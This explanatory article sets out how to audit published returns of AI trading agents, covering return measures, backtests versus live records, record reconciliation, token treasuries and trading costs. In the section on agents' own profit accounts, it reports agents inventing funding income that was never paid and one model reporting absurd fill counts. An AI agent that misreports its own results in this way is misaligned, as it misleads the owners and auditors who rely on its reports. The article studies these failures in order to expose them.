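# Measuring the real economic performance of AI trading and finance agents

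## What an AI trading agent is and what a return claim contains

An AI trading agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to buy or sell. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The program fetches prices and news, sends them to the model and passes the resulting orders to a broker or an exchange. Researchers began publishing complete systems of this kind around 2022, and by late 2026 several retail brokers were allowing such agents to access customers' accounts.

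Banks, universities and start-ups publish returns for AI trading agents, and newspapers turn them into headlines. A return is a single percentage, but the same percentage can come from very different records. The agent may have traded real or simulated money, the result may come from one agent or the best of eight, and it may be calculated before or after fees. Auditing a claim means finding out which kind of record it is based on and whether the percentage follows from that record.

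### One decision cycle

Suppose an agent manages $10,000 and runs once an hour. The program first collects current prices, recent news, and the account's cash and holdings. It writes these into a prompt, along with standing instructions (the goal, the permitted assets, the largest allowed position) and often some notes saved from earlier cycles. The model replies in text, usually in a fixed format that the program can read. The reply might be an instruction to buy 20 shares of a named company at up to $101 each, with a line of justification. The program checks the reply against its rules and rejects it if the account lacks the cash. If the reply passes, the program sends the order, though in some products it first waits for the owner to approve.

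By this time the price has moved. Suppose the prompt showed $100.00 and the broker fills the order at $100.10, plus a $1 fee. The 20 shares cost $2,003, which is $3 more than they would have cost at the price in the prompt. The account now holds $7,997 in cash and 20 shares, and both figures go into the next prompt.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the same loop into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the market's response feeding into the next decision. The record can be incomplete at each stage. An operator may restart the program after a crash, reword the prompt in a losing week or cancel an order by hand, and part of the return is then due to the operator.

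### Agents that trade, allocate or advise

Products sold as finance agents may trade, allocate money or give advice, and some never place an order. Agents that trade pick individual positions and send orders for them, often many times a day. Agents that allocate divide money between broad asset classes such as stocks and bonds. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which about 50 specialised agents forecast the returns of asset classes, build portfolios by more than 20 competing methods, and criticise and vote on each other's output. Agents that advise only make recommendations, such as Charles Schwab's AI-generated guidance for everyday investors, which is mentioned in EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. An advising agent has no return of its own until someone fixes a rule for turning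 its advice into trades, and the choice of rule can change the return.

The brokers' products fall somewhere between trading and advising. Robinhood, a US broker, announced agent trading in May 2026. The agent uses a separate account and can reach only the money the customer deposits there (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). Robinhood (2026) promised that customers could disable an agent instantly. In September the company released agents to millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). Customers approve each order by default, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported that they would soon be able to let the agent trade without approval.

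The crypto exchange Coinbase has let users connect their own agents since June. The Munich-based broker Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). Scalable's customers must approve every trade, and the assistants cannot withdraw money.

If a customer rejects a third of an agent's orders, the account's return reflects the customer's decisions as well as the agent's. Working out what the agent would have earned alone requires a log of the rejected orders.

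### The measures in a return claim

The return on an account is its change in value over a period divided by its value at the start. The benchmark return is the return on a stated passive alternative, such as an index fund, over the same period. The table covers four months for an invented agent and index fund, with no deposits or withdrawals and before costs.

| | Agent's account | Agent's return | Index fund | Fund's return |
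|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | | $10,000 | |
| Month 1 | $11,000 | +10% | $10,400 | +4% |
| Month 2 | $9,900 | −10% | $10,088 | −3% |
| Month 3 | $10,890 | +10% | $10,492 | +4% |
| Month 4 | $11,108 | +2% | $10,806 | +3% |

The agent returned 11.1% and the fund 8.1%, so the agent "beat the market" by three percentage points, but its value fluctuated much more. Volatility, the standard deviation of the periodic returns, was 9.5% a month for the agent and 3.4% for the fund. Drawdown, the fall in value from a peak to a later low, was 10% for the agent and 3% for the fund.

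The Sharpe ratio puts return and volatility together:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

The risk-free rate is what cash or short-term government debt pays, assumed here to be 0.3% a month. The agent's average monthly return was 3%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of (3.0 − 0.3) ÷ 9.5, or about 0.29. The fund's average was 2%, which gives about 0.50. The agent earned more than the fund but less per unit of risk, and an advertiser could truthfully cite either fact. The time unit also needs checking, because analysts usually quote Sharpe ratios per year. Multiplying the monthly ratios by the square root of 12 gives 0.99 for the agent and 1.75 for the fund.

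Volatility also lowers compound growth. An agent that starts with $10,000, gains 10% and then loses 10% ends with $9,900, although its average return is zero. The compound return per period is approximately the average return minus half the variance (volatility squared). An agent with a positive average return can therefore lose most of its money if it bets heavily enough.

Traders usually make large bets with leverage, which is the size of a position divided by the capital behind it. With $10,000 of capital and a $30,000 position, leverage is 3x, and a 5% fall in the asset costs 15% of the capital. Short selling is a bet that an asset's price will fall. The trader borrows the asset, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. The possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Perpetual futures, common in crypto, are contracts that follow an asset's price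 and never expire. They allow leverage and short positions without borrowing the asset. At regular intervals, traders on one side make a funding payment to those on the other, which keeps the contract's price near the asset's. For an agent that holds positions for days, funding can be a significant cost or source of income.

### Backtests, paper trading and live records

A backtest replays past market data and computes what a strategy would have earned. It costs little to run and can cover decades, including crashes that a new agent has never traded through. But nobody placed the orders, so every fill price is an assumption, and a language model may have been trained on text about the period it is tested on (look-ahead bias). Published backtests also may not subtract trading costs. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies in which a system output tradable actions and those actions were tested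 against a market, and 47 of these studies reported explicit transaction costs.

Paper trading means trading at current market prices with pretend money. It avoids the largest problem of backtests because nobody knows the future yet, provided that someone logs each decision when the agent makes it. The fills are still hypothetical, so a paper order never moves the market price or waits unfilled in a queue.

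A live record contains the results of orders placed with real money, including the prices the agent got and the broker's charges, but usually not the cost of the AI model. Live records tend to be short. The start-up Nof1 ran its Alpha Arena contest on US tech stocks for two weeks, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) counted a profit in six of 32 results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes six weeks of live trading by AI agents as a snapshot under one set of market conditions, not a definitive measure of long-term ability. Live records can also be selectively reported, since anyone can open ten accounts and publish only the best.

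### JPMorgan's agents and the 60/40 portfolio

In July 2026 strategists at the bank JPMorgan, led by Thomas Salopek, published a test of eight asset-allocation agents. All eight beat both the 60/40 portfolio (the traditional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds) and the bank's own rules-based model, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each classified the market's regime, such as stagflation (weak growth with high inflation) or "risk-off" (investors fleeing risky assets), and set its mix of assets to match.

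*AI基金经理更厉害？*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over twenty simulated years, with lower volatility. That is a better combination of return and volatility than the agent in the table achieved. If the 60/40 portfolio had earned 7% a year, $10,000 would have grown to about $38,700 over the twenty years, compared with about $44,100 at 7.7%.

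No real money was invested, since the whole period was a backtest. The 0.7 points came from the best of eight agents, and an investor choosing among them twenty years ago could not have known which one would finish first. All eight won, which eases this concern somewhat, but they shared a task, a history and probably a good deal of training text, so their wins are much weaker evidence than wins in eight independent tests would be.

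The comparison portfolio is fair for an agent that moves money between stocks and bonds, but the coverage uses "beat" in more than one sense. EMARKETER specifies that the agents beat the bank's rules-based model on a risk-adjusted basis. The biggest gap is that PYMNTS, EMARKETER and 李 do not say whether the result is before or after trading costs. The margin is only 0.7 points a year, and an agent that changes its mix often could spend that much on trading.

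Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reported that the researchers could not rule out that the systems had essentially cheated by using what they already knew. The strategists also warned against overconfident AI judgments drawn from in-sample backtests, meaning tests on the data that shaped the system, and said they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". The simulation justifies a paper-trading test of the eight agents, but it is poor evidence of what they would earn.

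### Claude and the 76%

The second claim, from the headline of Hong's article in *Fortune*, is that Claude had a 76% win rate in a test against human traders, with a catch. Bell, Haghani and White (2026) ran the test for the investment firm Elm Wealth and described it in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* Players see a *Wall Street Journal* front page one day before publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out, and bet on or against the S&P 500 index of US stocks and 30-year US government bonds. The test uses fifteen days, one from each year between 2008 and 2022, all from the more volatile half of trading days.

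The human traders in the 76% figure were visitors to Elm's website who played with pretend money over roughly 200 sessions. About half made a profit and a fifth went bust. They are a weak comparison group because Elm found that earlier web players did substantially worse than 120 finance-trained adults whom it had given $50 each to bet with, and those adults only broke even on average. Elm also invited a handful of very successful professional traders, whose results were closer to the models'. They guessed market direction about as well as Claude and ChatGPT and turned the starting $1 million into $2.3 million on average, compared with an average of $2.6 million over ten rounds for the base version of Claude.

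Hong reports that the results came with high risk. Elm had told the models to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all of their financial wealth at stake. Claude's average stock position was 10.8 times its capital. At that size, a 5% move in the wrong direction loses more than half the account, and a move of a little over 9% loses all of it. By Elm's count, the US market has moved more than 9% on seven days since 2000. Elm compared Claude's risk with the Merton share, a rule that sets the right volatility at the Sharpe ratio divided by the investor's aversion to risk. For Claude's daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.3 and an ordinary aversion of 2 to 4, the rule gives daily volatility of 7.5% to 15%, but Claude's was 33%.

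Google's Gemini did much worse with the same habit, and its high-reasoning version finished with roughly half its money. That version averaged a gain of 8.3% a day with volatility of 53%, which the approximation above converts to a compound loss of about 6% a day.

How much of the final wealth came from bet size is clear from a further trial. Elm ran a stronger Claude model twice, the second time after instructing it to read the firm's book on sizing investments:

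| Claude, high-reasoning version | Bets in the right direction | Daily Sharpe ratio | Average stock position | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the book | 67.9% | 0.50 | 5.2x | $3.34 million |
| With the book | 65.3% | 0.47 | 1.7x | $1.37 million |

The forecasting was nearly identical, but final wealth differed by a factor of more than two. A win rate that counts who finished richer, as the 76% does, therefore mixes forecasting skill with whatever else affected final wealth.

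A larger problem is that the game gives players the next day's newspaper, which no real trader has. The base Claude's daily Sharpe ratio of 0.31 would be nearly 5 a year if it could play every trading day. A figure that high should make any reader suspect that the trader had information about the future. Costs matter less here than they do for JPMorgan. Elm Wealth's *Crystal Ball Trading Challenge*, the public version of the game, includes no trading or financing costs, but at Claude's average positions, a cost of one basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) each way would take only about 0.4% of capital a day from an average daily gain of 10.5%.

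The sample is also smaller than ten independent rounds would provide, because the models faced the same fifteen days each time. Their bets still varied between rounds, with ChatGPT's stock position on the first day ranging from ten times its capital short to six times long. Elm warns that results in a simulated exercise do not indicate an ability to earn returns in real markets. The test is decent evidence that some models can connect economic news with the direction of markets, and that in 2026 they bet too much on those predictions.

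### The order of an audit

The questions asked about these two claims are part of a longer audit. The auditor first rebuilds the record of every order, fill, fee and deposit, then computes the return from it and subtracts any costs missing from the account statement. Next, the auditor looks for agents and periods that the publisher left out, because the net return of the best of eight agents, even if correct, was selected for being high. If the evidence is a backtest, the auditor then checks what information the model could have had. The remaining steps cover luck, exposure and the report, in that order.

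Statistical tests for luck come only at this point, because testing leaked or selected data produces a precise result for the wrong number. The next step is to check market exposure. In the first table, the agent's returns mostly rose and fell with the index fund's but by larger amounts, so an investor who had bought the fund with borrowed money might have earned as much without the agent. The written report comes last, with enough of the record attached for someone else to repeat the work.

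## Rebuilding the full record and computing the return

To check a published return, an auditor first lists everything that changed the account's value or the agent's behaviour between the start and end dates, including trades, deposits, restarts, prompt changes and anything a person did by hand. An omitted operation is anything on this list that is missing from the publisher's record. Some omissions barely matter, but one missing deposit can make a loss look like a gain of several hundred percent.

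### What a complete record holds

| Operation | What to record | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Time, asset, quantity, price limit, and the prompt and reply behind the order | Nobody can connect a trade to a decision |
| Fills | Quantity, price and fee, and whether the money was real | Assumed prices replace the prices the agent got |
| Rejections | Who or what blocked the order, and why | The agent looks more reliable than it is |
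| Liquidations | Position, price and loss | The largest losses disappear |
| Funding payments | Amount, direction and time | Profits on positions held for days come out wrong |
| Deposits and withdrawals | Amount, time, and the account's value just before | New money looks like profit, and money taken out looks like loss |
| Open positions | Quantity and market price at both dates | Losses on unsold assets disappear |
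| Restarts | Time offline, and what the agent remembered afterwards | Missed trades look like decisions not to trade |
| Changes of model or prompt | Old version, new version and date | One return mixes the work of two different agents |
| Human interventions | Approvals, cancellations, pauses and manual trades | The agent gets credit or blame for a person's decisions |

A few missing liquidations can hide most of an agent's losses. An exchange liquidates, or forcibly closes, a leveraged position when the trader has too little capital left to cover further losses. The DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, ran several hundred user-configured agents, mostly with pretend money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,400 of these agents' closed positions. Only 205 of them (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but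 they accounted for 74% of the gross loss.

The record should include rejected orders, because a return computed as if every order had been filled would include trades that never happened. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models separate paper-trading accounts in six cryptocurrencies. Over about eight days the models placed 338 valid orders, and the program's risk checks blocked 117 of them. In a two-day trial with US shares and funds, 63 of 168 orders went through, and most of the others failed because no market price was available then.

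A success rate can also leave out rejected orders. In DX Terminal Pro, an earlier DX contest, 3,505 user-funded agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled. That rate covers only orders that had passed the program's checks; malformed and rejected outputs were counted separately.

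Changes to the model or prompt are harder to trace than trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors update hosted models without notice. The model an operator tested may therefore not be the one trading a month later. For the fleet, Barton and colleagues look up the prompt template and settings in force at each decision. This can still miss text that the agent is using. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that had been deleted from its settings, and it was still citing that text three weeks after the deletion. An auditor therefore needs the whole prompt for every decision, including any notes the agent had saved.

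Owners in DX Terminal Pro could not choose individual trades, but they could intervene by rewriting the strategy, pausing the agent, withdrawing unallocated funds or triggering an emergency liquidation. If an owner paused the agent the night before a crash, the owner avoided the loss, not the agent.

Published research rarely keeps records this complete. Ren and colleagues checked studies of trading agents for five items: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and human interventions. By their provisional count, the most any study recorded was three.

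### Reconciling the log with outside records

The operator's log is one party's version of events. To reconcile it, the auditor compares it with records that the operator cannot edit, such as the broker's statement or the exchange's trade history. For crypto agents the outside record can be the blockchain itself, a public ledger on which anyone can look up a wallet's transactions. Between any two statements, these equations should hold:

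Cash at end = cash at start − purchases + sales − fees ± funding + deposits − withdrawals

Units at end = units at start + units bought − units sold ± units transferred

The agent in the earlier example started with $10,000, bought 20 shares at $100.10 and paid a $1 fee, so the first equation gives $7,997 in cash. If the broker's statement shows $7,990, the log is missing $7 of costs or withdrawals, and the auditor has to find them before computing the return.

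Partial fills are a common reason an agent's own book differs from its broker's statement. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent buys 2,000 Nvidia shares and two days later orders another 1,000. The broker fills only 800 of the second order, so its statement shows 2,800 shares while the agent's book shows 3,000. If the agent later decides to sell everything, it will sell 200 shares it does not own and end up with an unintended short position.

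An agent can trade for a long time with an incorrect record of its holdings. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes backtests in which researchers corrupted two agents' records of their positions. One agent's return fell from +0.91% to −61.02%, while the other's rose from 7.81% to 9.83%. A good return is therefore not evidence that an agent's record of its holdings was accurate.

A blockchain lets the auditor rebuild both equations without asking the operator for anything. But the ledger records movements of funds, not the reasons for them. A transfer from the operator's second wallet looks the same as a gift from another project, so the auditor has to label every incoming transfer before treating it as a deposit or as income. The operator may also have undisclosed wallets.

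Agreement between two records means little if both came from the same source. Tian and colleagues checked cash and units in 7,609 trading rounds, and every round balanced. But their own program had simulated the fills from live market prices, so the result shows that the arithmetic was consistent, not that an exchange would have executed the orders. Ren and colleagues rank the agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence, the operator's internal logs one step higher, and confirmation from an exchange, broker or blockchain as the strongest.

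Reconciliation also exposes gaps between a simulated record and an actual account. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a paper account at a broker from March to August 2026 and later replayed their strategy on historical data. Over the dates both records cover, the replay earned 25.8 percentage points more than the account. Part of the gap came from a period when the account had no fills, and part from leftover holdings. The figure to audit is the 34.5% gain that the broker recorded.

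### Why the agent's own account of its profit does not count

Many agents write a summary after each cycle, and any profit figure in it is convenient to publish. The DX Research Group does not accept such figures and counts profit only if someone can reconstruct it from fills. Barton and colleagues found agents claiming income from funding payments on a venue that paid none. The fleet's paper-trading engine recorded zero funding across all 14,596 fills, so the agents had made the income up. The error can also grow, because a false entry in an agent's notes goes into its next prompt as fact.

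Tian and colleagues measured how often agents' reports are wrong under easy conditions. After each round, the program gave the model a receipt showing its cash, total account value, holdings and order statuses, then asked for the same facts in a fixed format. Across the ten models, 90.8% of the crypto reports were correct, but only 14.3% of DeepSeek V3.2's were. It reported two fills in one round without orders and 1,584,655,368 fills in another.

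Most of the failed reports (395 of 668) were text that the program could not parse, so the failure rate overstates how often models got a number wrong. But these models only had to copy figures from a receipt they were given. An agent that summarises a month of trading from its own notes has a much harder task.

### Realized and unrealized profit

Once the record balances, the auditor can compute the profit. Realized profit comes from assets the agent has sold, and unrealized profit is the gain or loss on assets it still holds:

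Realized profit = sum of (units sold × (sale price − purchase price))

Unrealized profit = units still held × current price − what those units cost

Total profit = realized profit + unrealized profit

An agent that has bought the same asset at several prices needs a rule for deciding which units it sold. The usual rule is first in, first out, which matches each sale to the oldest units still held. Suppose an agent buys 10 tokens at $100 and 10 more at $120, then sells 15 at $130. The sale covers the first ten tokens, for a profit of $300, and five of the second ten, for a profit of $50, so the realized profit is $350. The price then falls to $90. The five remaining tokens cost $600 and are worth $450, an unrealized loss of $150. The total profit is $200 before fees.

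If the agent matches sales to its newest units instead, realized profit falls to $250 and the unrealized loss shrinks to $50. The total is still $200, because it equals the sale proceeds plus the value of the remaining units, minus the cost of everything bought. The matching rule only moves profit between realized and unrealized, so a publisher who reports realized profit alone can choose a rule that makes the results look better.

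Leaving out open positions distorts results more than a convenient matching rule does. Barton and colleagues found that counting only closed positions drops half of the position histories in their data, and the missing half is unlikely to resemble the rest. For example, an agent might sell its winners quickly and hold its losers, hoping they recover. After a month, it has closed five positions with a gain of $100 each and still holds five that are down $150 each. Its closed trades show a $500 profit and a 100% win rate, but the account has lost $250.

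Unrealized profit depends on the price used to value the assets still held, and that price may be unreliable. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020), which covers the Global Investment Performance Standards, uses fair value, the amount an asset would fetch in an orderly sale between willing parties, based on the quoted price if the asset trades in an active market. For a share in a large company, fair value is the market price. For a small crypto token, the last trade may have involved a few hundred dollars, and multiplying that trade's price by a holding of several million tokens gives a figure that no buyer would pay.

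A chart line drawn across a gap in price data would hide any fall and recovery inside the gap. Tian and colleagues left roughly the first 21 hours of their main test off the chart because they could not confirm that those prices were fresh, and they broke the line wherever later data were missing for more than five minutes.

### Time-weighted and money-weighted return

Dividing the profit by the starting balance gives the right percentage only if nobody added or withdrew money. If someone did, there are two standard ways to compute the return.

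The time-weighted return cancels out the effect of deposits and withdrawals. The auditor values the account just before each one, which splits the record into periods without any, and then compounds the returns of those periods, r₁ to rₙ:

Time-weighted return = (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + rₙ) − 1

The money-weighted return is the single constant rate at which every dollar, counted from the day it arrived, would have grown to the final balance. It is the rate r that solves this equation:

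Final value = C₀(1 + r)ᵀ + C₁(1 + r)ᵀ⁻ᵗ¹ + C₂(1 + r)ᵀ⁻ᵗ² + …

Here C₀ is the starting money, C₁ is a deposit made at time t₁ (a withdrawal is a negative deposit), and T is the length of the whole record. With several deposits there is no simple formula for r, so a spreadsheet finds it by trial and error.

Suppose a user gives an agent $10,000, is delighted with the first month and adds $100,000:

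| Event | Account value |
|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 |
| Month 1: the agent gains 50% | $15,000 |
| The user deposits $100,000 | $115,000 |
| Month 2: the agent loses 10% | $103,500 |

The time-weighted return is 1.5 × 0.9 − 1, or +35%, but the user has paid in $110,000 and has $103,500 left, a loss of $6,500, or 5.9%. The money-weighted equation is 10,000(1 + r)² + 100,000(1 + r) = 103,500, which gives r = −5.4% a month, or −10.6% over the two months. The two-month loss is larger than 5.9% because $100,000 of the deposits was in the account for only one month. The user had an average of $60,000 paid in over the two months, and $6,500 is 10.8% of that.

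All of these figures are correct. The time-weighted return is based on what a dollar invested at the start and left alone would have become, here $1.35. It is the usual measure of the agent's decisions, since the agent did not choose when the $100,000 arrived. The money-weighted return measures how this user's money did, given when the user paid it in. The dollar loss shows that the user is worse off. If the deposit is missing from the record, the account seems to have grown from $10,000 to $103,500, a return of +935%.

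The time-weighted return is a fair measure of the agent only if the user alone decides when to pay in. If the product urges customers to add money after a good month, the operator is partly responsible for the timing, and the money-weighted return is the better test. The time-weighted return also gives a month with $10,000 in the account the same weight as a month with $115,000. This can overstate the performance of a strategy that works only with small sums because larger orders move prices against the trader.

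Converting a short record to a yearly rate can also make it look much better. A 35% gain every two months would compound to about 505% a year. CFA Institute forbids firms that follow its standards from annualizing returns for periods shorter than one year.

### Whose return: agents' treasuries and their token holders

When an agent trades in a customer's brokerage account, the customer owns what the agent buys. With many crypto agents, a project instead sells its own token to the public and keeps a treasury, a pool of assets in the project's wallet that the agent is supposed to trade. Token buyers do not necessarily own any part of the treasury, so the agent's profit and the investors' profit are separate quantities.

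Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) measured both in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. Two of the three work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. The team started with about 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, along with a database of venture-funded companies. They kept the 1,035 projects that ran on decentralized finance protocols (financial services built on public blockchains), were mainly for investment, and presented themselves as using AI.

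From these, the team chose ten for closer study, favouring the largest in each type of strategy. They describe the sample as purposive and not statistically representative of the whole market. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. Two put money into passive strategies such as lending vaults, and five gave advice or ran simulated trades.

The profit calculation required projects with a known treasury address, a traded token and visible transactions. It therefore covers a different but overlapping group of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, seven of which used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. The team excluded agents on a rival platform, Virtuals, because users there must buy the platform's token before buying any agent's token, so the team could not assign holdings of the platform token to a particular agent.

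The team had no list of individual trades. Its data gave each wallet's balance at the end of each day and each token's median price that day. The team counted a rise in a balance as a purchase and a fall as a sale, both at that day's median price. It then matched sales to purchases first in, first out, and valued any remaining tokens at the latest price.

The method is known to count some transfers as trades and to miss trades that cancel out within a day. Suppose a wallet holds 1,000 tokens on Monday and 1,500 on Tuesday, when the price is $2. The calculation records a purchase of 500 tokens for $1,000, even if the extra tokens were a gift. If the wallet instead buys and sells 500 tokens on the same day, the calculation records no trade.

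At the latest snapshot, dated to the end of February 2026, the 11 treasuries were up $34.3 million in total, while 925,323 token-holding wallets were down $191.7 million. The totals hide large differences between projects:

| Project | Treasury | Token holders, total | Wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | Large gain | About −$4.5 million | 323,320 |
| Truth Terminal | Loss | +$24.1 million | 287,946 |
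| Zerebro | Gain | +$8.4 million | 222,433 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | Gain | About −$166 million | 9,982 |

The approximate figures multiply the average result per wallet by the number of wallets. On that basis, Aiccelerate DAO has about 1% of the wallets but accounts for some 86% of the holders' net loss. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. A founder or early backer who received free tokens could show such a loss, because the method treats a transfer as a purchase at the market price. The $191.7 million may therefore include money that holders never paid.

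Other results in the study do not depend on one project. The median wallet lost money or roughly broke even in each of the 11 projects, and 62% of all wallets lost money. The top 1% of winning wallets (2,590 wallets) made 81.4% of the gains.

Treasuries and token holders can fare so differently because the treasuries hold baskets of other tokens, while the public holds the project's own token, whose price depends mainly on demand for that token. The ai16z token's market value peaked at $2.7 billion, while the treasury never held more than $23 million. If the agent had doubled the treasury at its largest, the profit would have been less than 1% of the token's peak market value. The projects' tokens fell 93% on average from their highs, whereas SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency, fell 54% from peak to trough.

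The treasuries' $34.3 million is not a return either, because it is a dollar amount with no invested capital to divide it by. Part of it is unrealized profit on tokens with a total market value under $10 million, and selling a large holding of such tokens would push the price down.

### Proof that an AI made the trades

Four of the ten projects in the closer study had public wallets, but Yu and colleagues could not verify that an AI was trading in any of them. A blockchain accepts a transaction if it carries a valid signature from the wallet's private key, and the signature is the same kind whether a program or a person uses the key. The ElizaOS code is public, but the settings of each agent built with it are not, and many of those agents have no trading plug-in.

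Interviews with developers added to the doubts. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services and that few could do advanced trading. Only these two teams were interviewed, and both were speaking about other people's agents as well as their own.

A broker's statement also doesn't show whether a language model made the trading decisions. Jia and colleagues recorded a 34.5% gain for a system that uses language models to analyze company news and the economy. The models made none of the decisions behind that gain, because the account ran on fallbacks throughout the recorded period. Fallbacks are fixed rules that take over when the model gives no usable reply. Jia and colleagues disclose this prominently, but you could not tell from the statement alone. The log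 of every decision should therefore record whether the program used the model's reply or a fallback.

A log kept by the operator can connect each trade to a model's reply. For every decision in DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues kept the owner's settings, the full prompt, the model's response, the result of the program's checks, the portfolio and the resulting blockchain transaction. The owner's settings were also on the blockchain, so outsiders can check them, but the prompts and responses come from the operator's own files.

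An outsider could test those files by running a recorded prompt through the model again, but models do not always give the same answer twice. Ren and colleagues cite a test with more than 4,700 repeat runs in which leading models repeated their decisions in only 50% to 96% of cases. A different answer may therefore come from an altered log or from ordinary randomness. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes a system that makes every model call exactly reproducible, so that any mismatch is evidence of a change.

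Other designs attach the proof to the trade itself. *VET Your Agent* (2025) presents VeriTrade, an agent that fetches market data, asks a language model for a decision and trades on a decentralized exchange. With each trade it submits evidence that its declared configuration produced the decision, and anyone can check this evidence without trusting whoever runs the computer. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a hardware method in which the agent's code runs in a sealed area of a processor, and the processor signs a statement that the code is genuine and unaltered.

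These proofs can establish that a particular program produced a trade, but the program's owner may have rewritten its prompt shortly before. Someone may also have deposited or withdrawn money, or paused the agent, between trades. An auditor still needs the log of prompt changes and interventions to know how much of the return to credit to the AI.

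## Subtracting trading, financing and computing costs

A broker's statement already reflects fill prices and commission, but a return from a backtest or a paper account is net only of the costs programmed into it. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examines 75 trading tests of systems built on language models. Of these, 51% deducted no trading costs, 40% deducted a flat rate (typically 5 to 20 basis points) and 9% estimated costs from market data. The tests come from papers in one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

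An auditor can work through the costs in the order they arise:

| Cost | How to measure it | How simulations usually omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The broker's statement | They charge nothing, or a flat rate without minimum charges |
| Spread | Half the gap between the best buying and selling prices when the order arrives | They fill orders at the last traded price |
| Slippage | The price change between the prompt and the order's arrival | They fill orders at the price in the prompt |
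| Market impact | The order's size as a share of daily volume, put into the formula below | They let an order of any size trade at one price |
| Funding and borrowing | Payments on the exchange's or broker's statement | They let the agent hold leveraged and short positions for free |
| Exchange and blockchain fees | The fee schedule and the transaction record | They charge nothing, or ignore fees on failed transactions |
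| Management fees | The customer's contract | They report the strategy's return instead of the customer's |
| Data | Invoices for prices and news | They treat data as a research expense |
| Model calls | Logged tokens times the price on that date | The bill never touches the trading account |
| Human supervision | Hours worked times an hourly rate | They treat the owner's time as free |

### What one order costs

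In the earlier example, the agent bought 20 shares at $100.10 each and paid a $1 fee, for a total cost 15 basis points above the $100.00 price in the prompt. Suppose that when the order arrived, the best buyer offered $100.02 and the cheapest seller asked $100.08. The midpoint had risen from $100.00 to $100.05, so slippage cost 5 basis points. Buying at the seller's price added 3, half the spread. Market impact added 2, because too few shares were on sale at $100.08 and the order had to take some at higher prices. The $1 fee added the remaining 5. If the sale costs as much as the purchase, the share has to rise by 30 basis points before the agent makes a profit. Some publishers use "slippage" for the whole gap between the prompt price and the fill price, so an auditor should check the definition before adding up the items.

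Agents that debate before trading take longer to place an order. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate that each round of debate adds one to three seconds and that two rounds can cost 5 to 20 basis points. That estimate looks high for shares in large companies, because a share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves only about 3 basis points in six seconds, and half the time it moves in the agent's favour.

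In thin markets, the missing depth can matter more than everything else. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) replayed strategies on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. One order for ten contracts bought 0.63 of them at 25 cents and the other 9.37 at 75 cents. The order cost $7.19, but a backtest that filled all of it at the best price would have recorded $2.50.

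### Fill assumptions

Every backtest needs a rule for when and at what price an order trades. If an agent reads the closing price and then buys at that same close, the backtest is using a price that was no longer available when the agent decided. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) lists same-close fills and missing costs among the assumptions most likely to change a study's conclusion. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses a stricter rule, in which agents decide after the close and their orders fill at the next day's open. Each fill costs 5 basis points, a tenth of the overnight price gap, and market impact, and no order may exceed 1% of the stock's average daily volume.

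*AlphaOpsBench* used two simulators with different fill rules. One replayed recorded order books and filled about 26% of orders, and none of the strategies it tested made money on average. The other assumed buyers and sellers were available wherever trades had recently happened. It filled more than 95% of orders, and nearly every strategy averaged a profit. The simulators ran different mixes of strategies and time windows, so fills do not account for the whole difference in results.

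The fill rule can also determine which agent ranks first in a comparison. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested twelve trading policies, five of them using language models, on identical synthetic price paths under six sets of fill rules. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between near-ideal fills and delayed, partial fills, tau was 0.82 in calm markets but 0.21 in volatile ones, where every language-model policy rose two to seven places when fills were delayed and partial.

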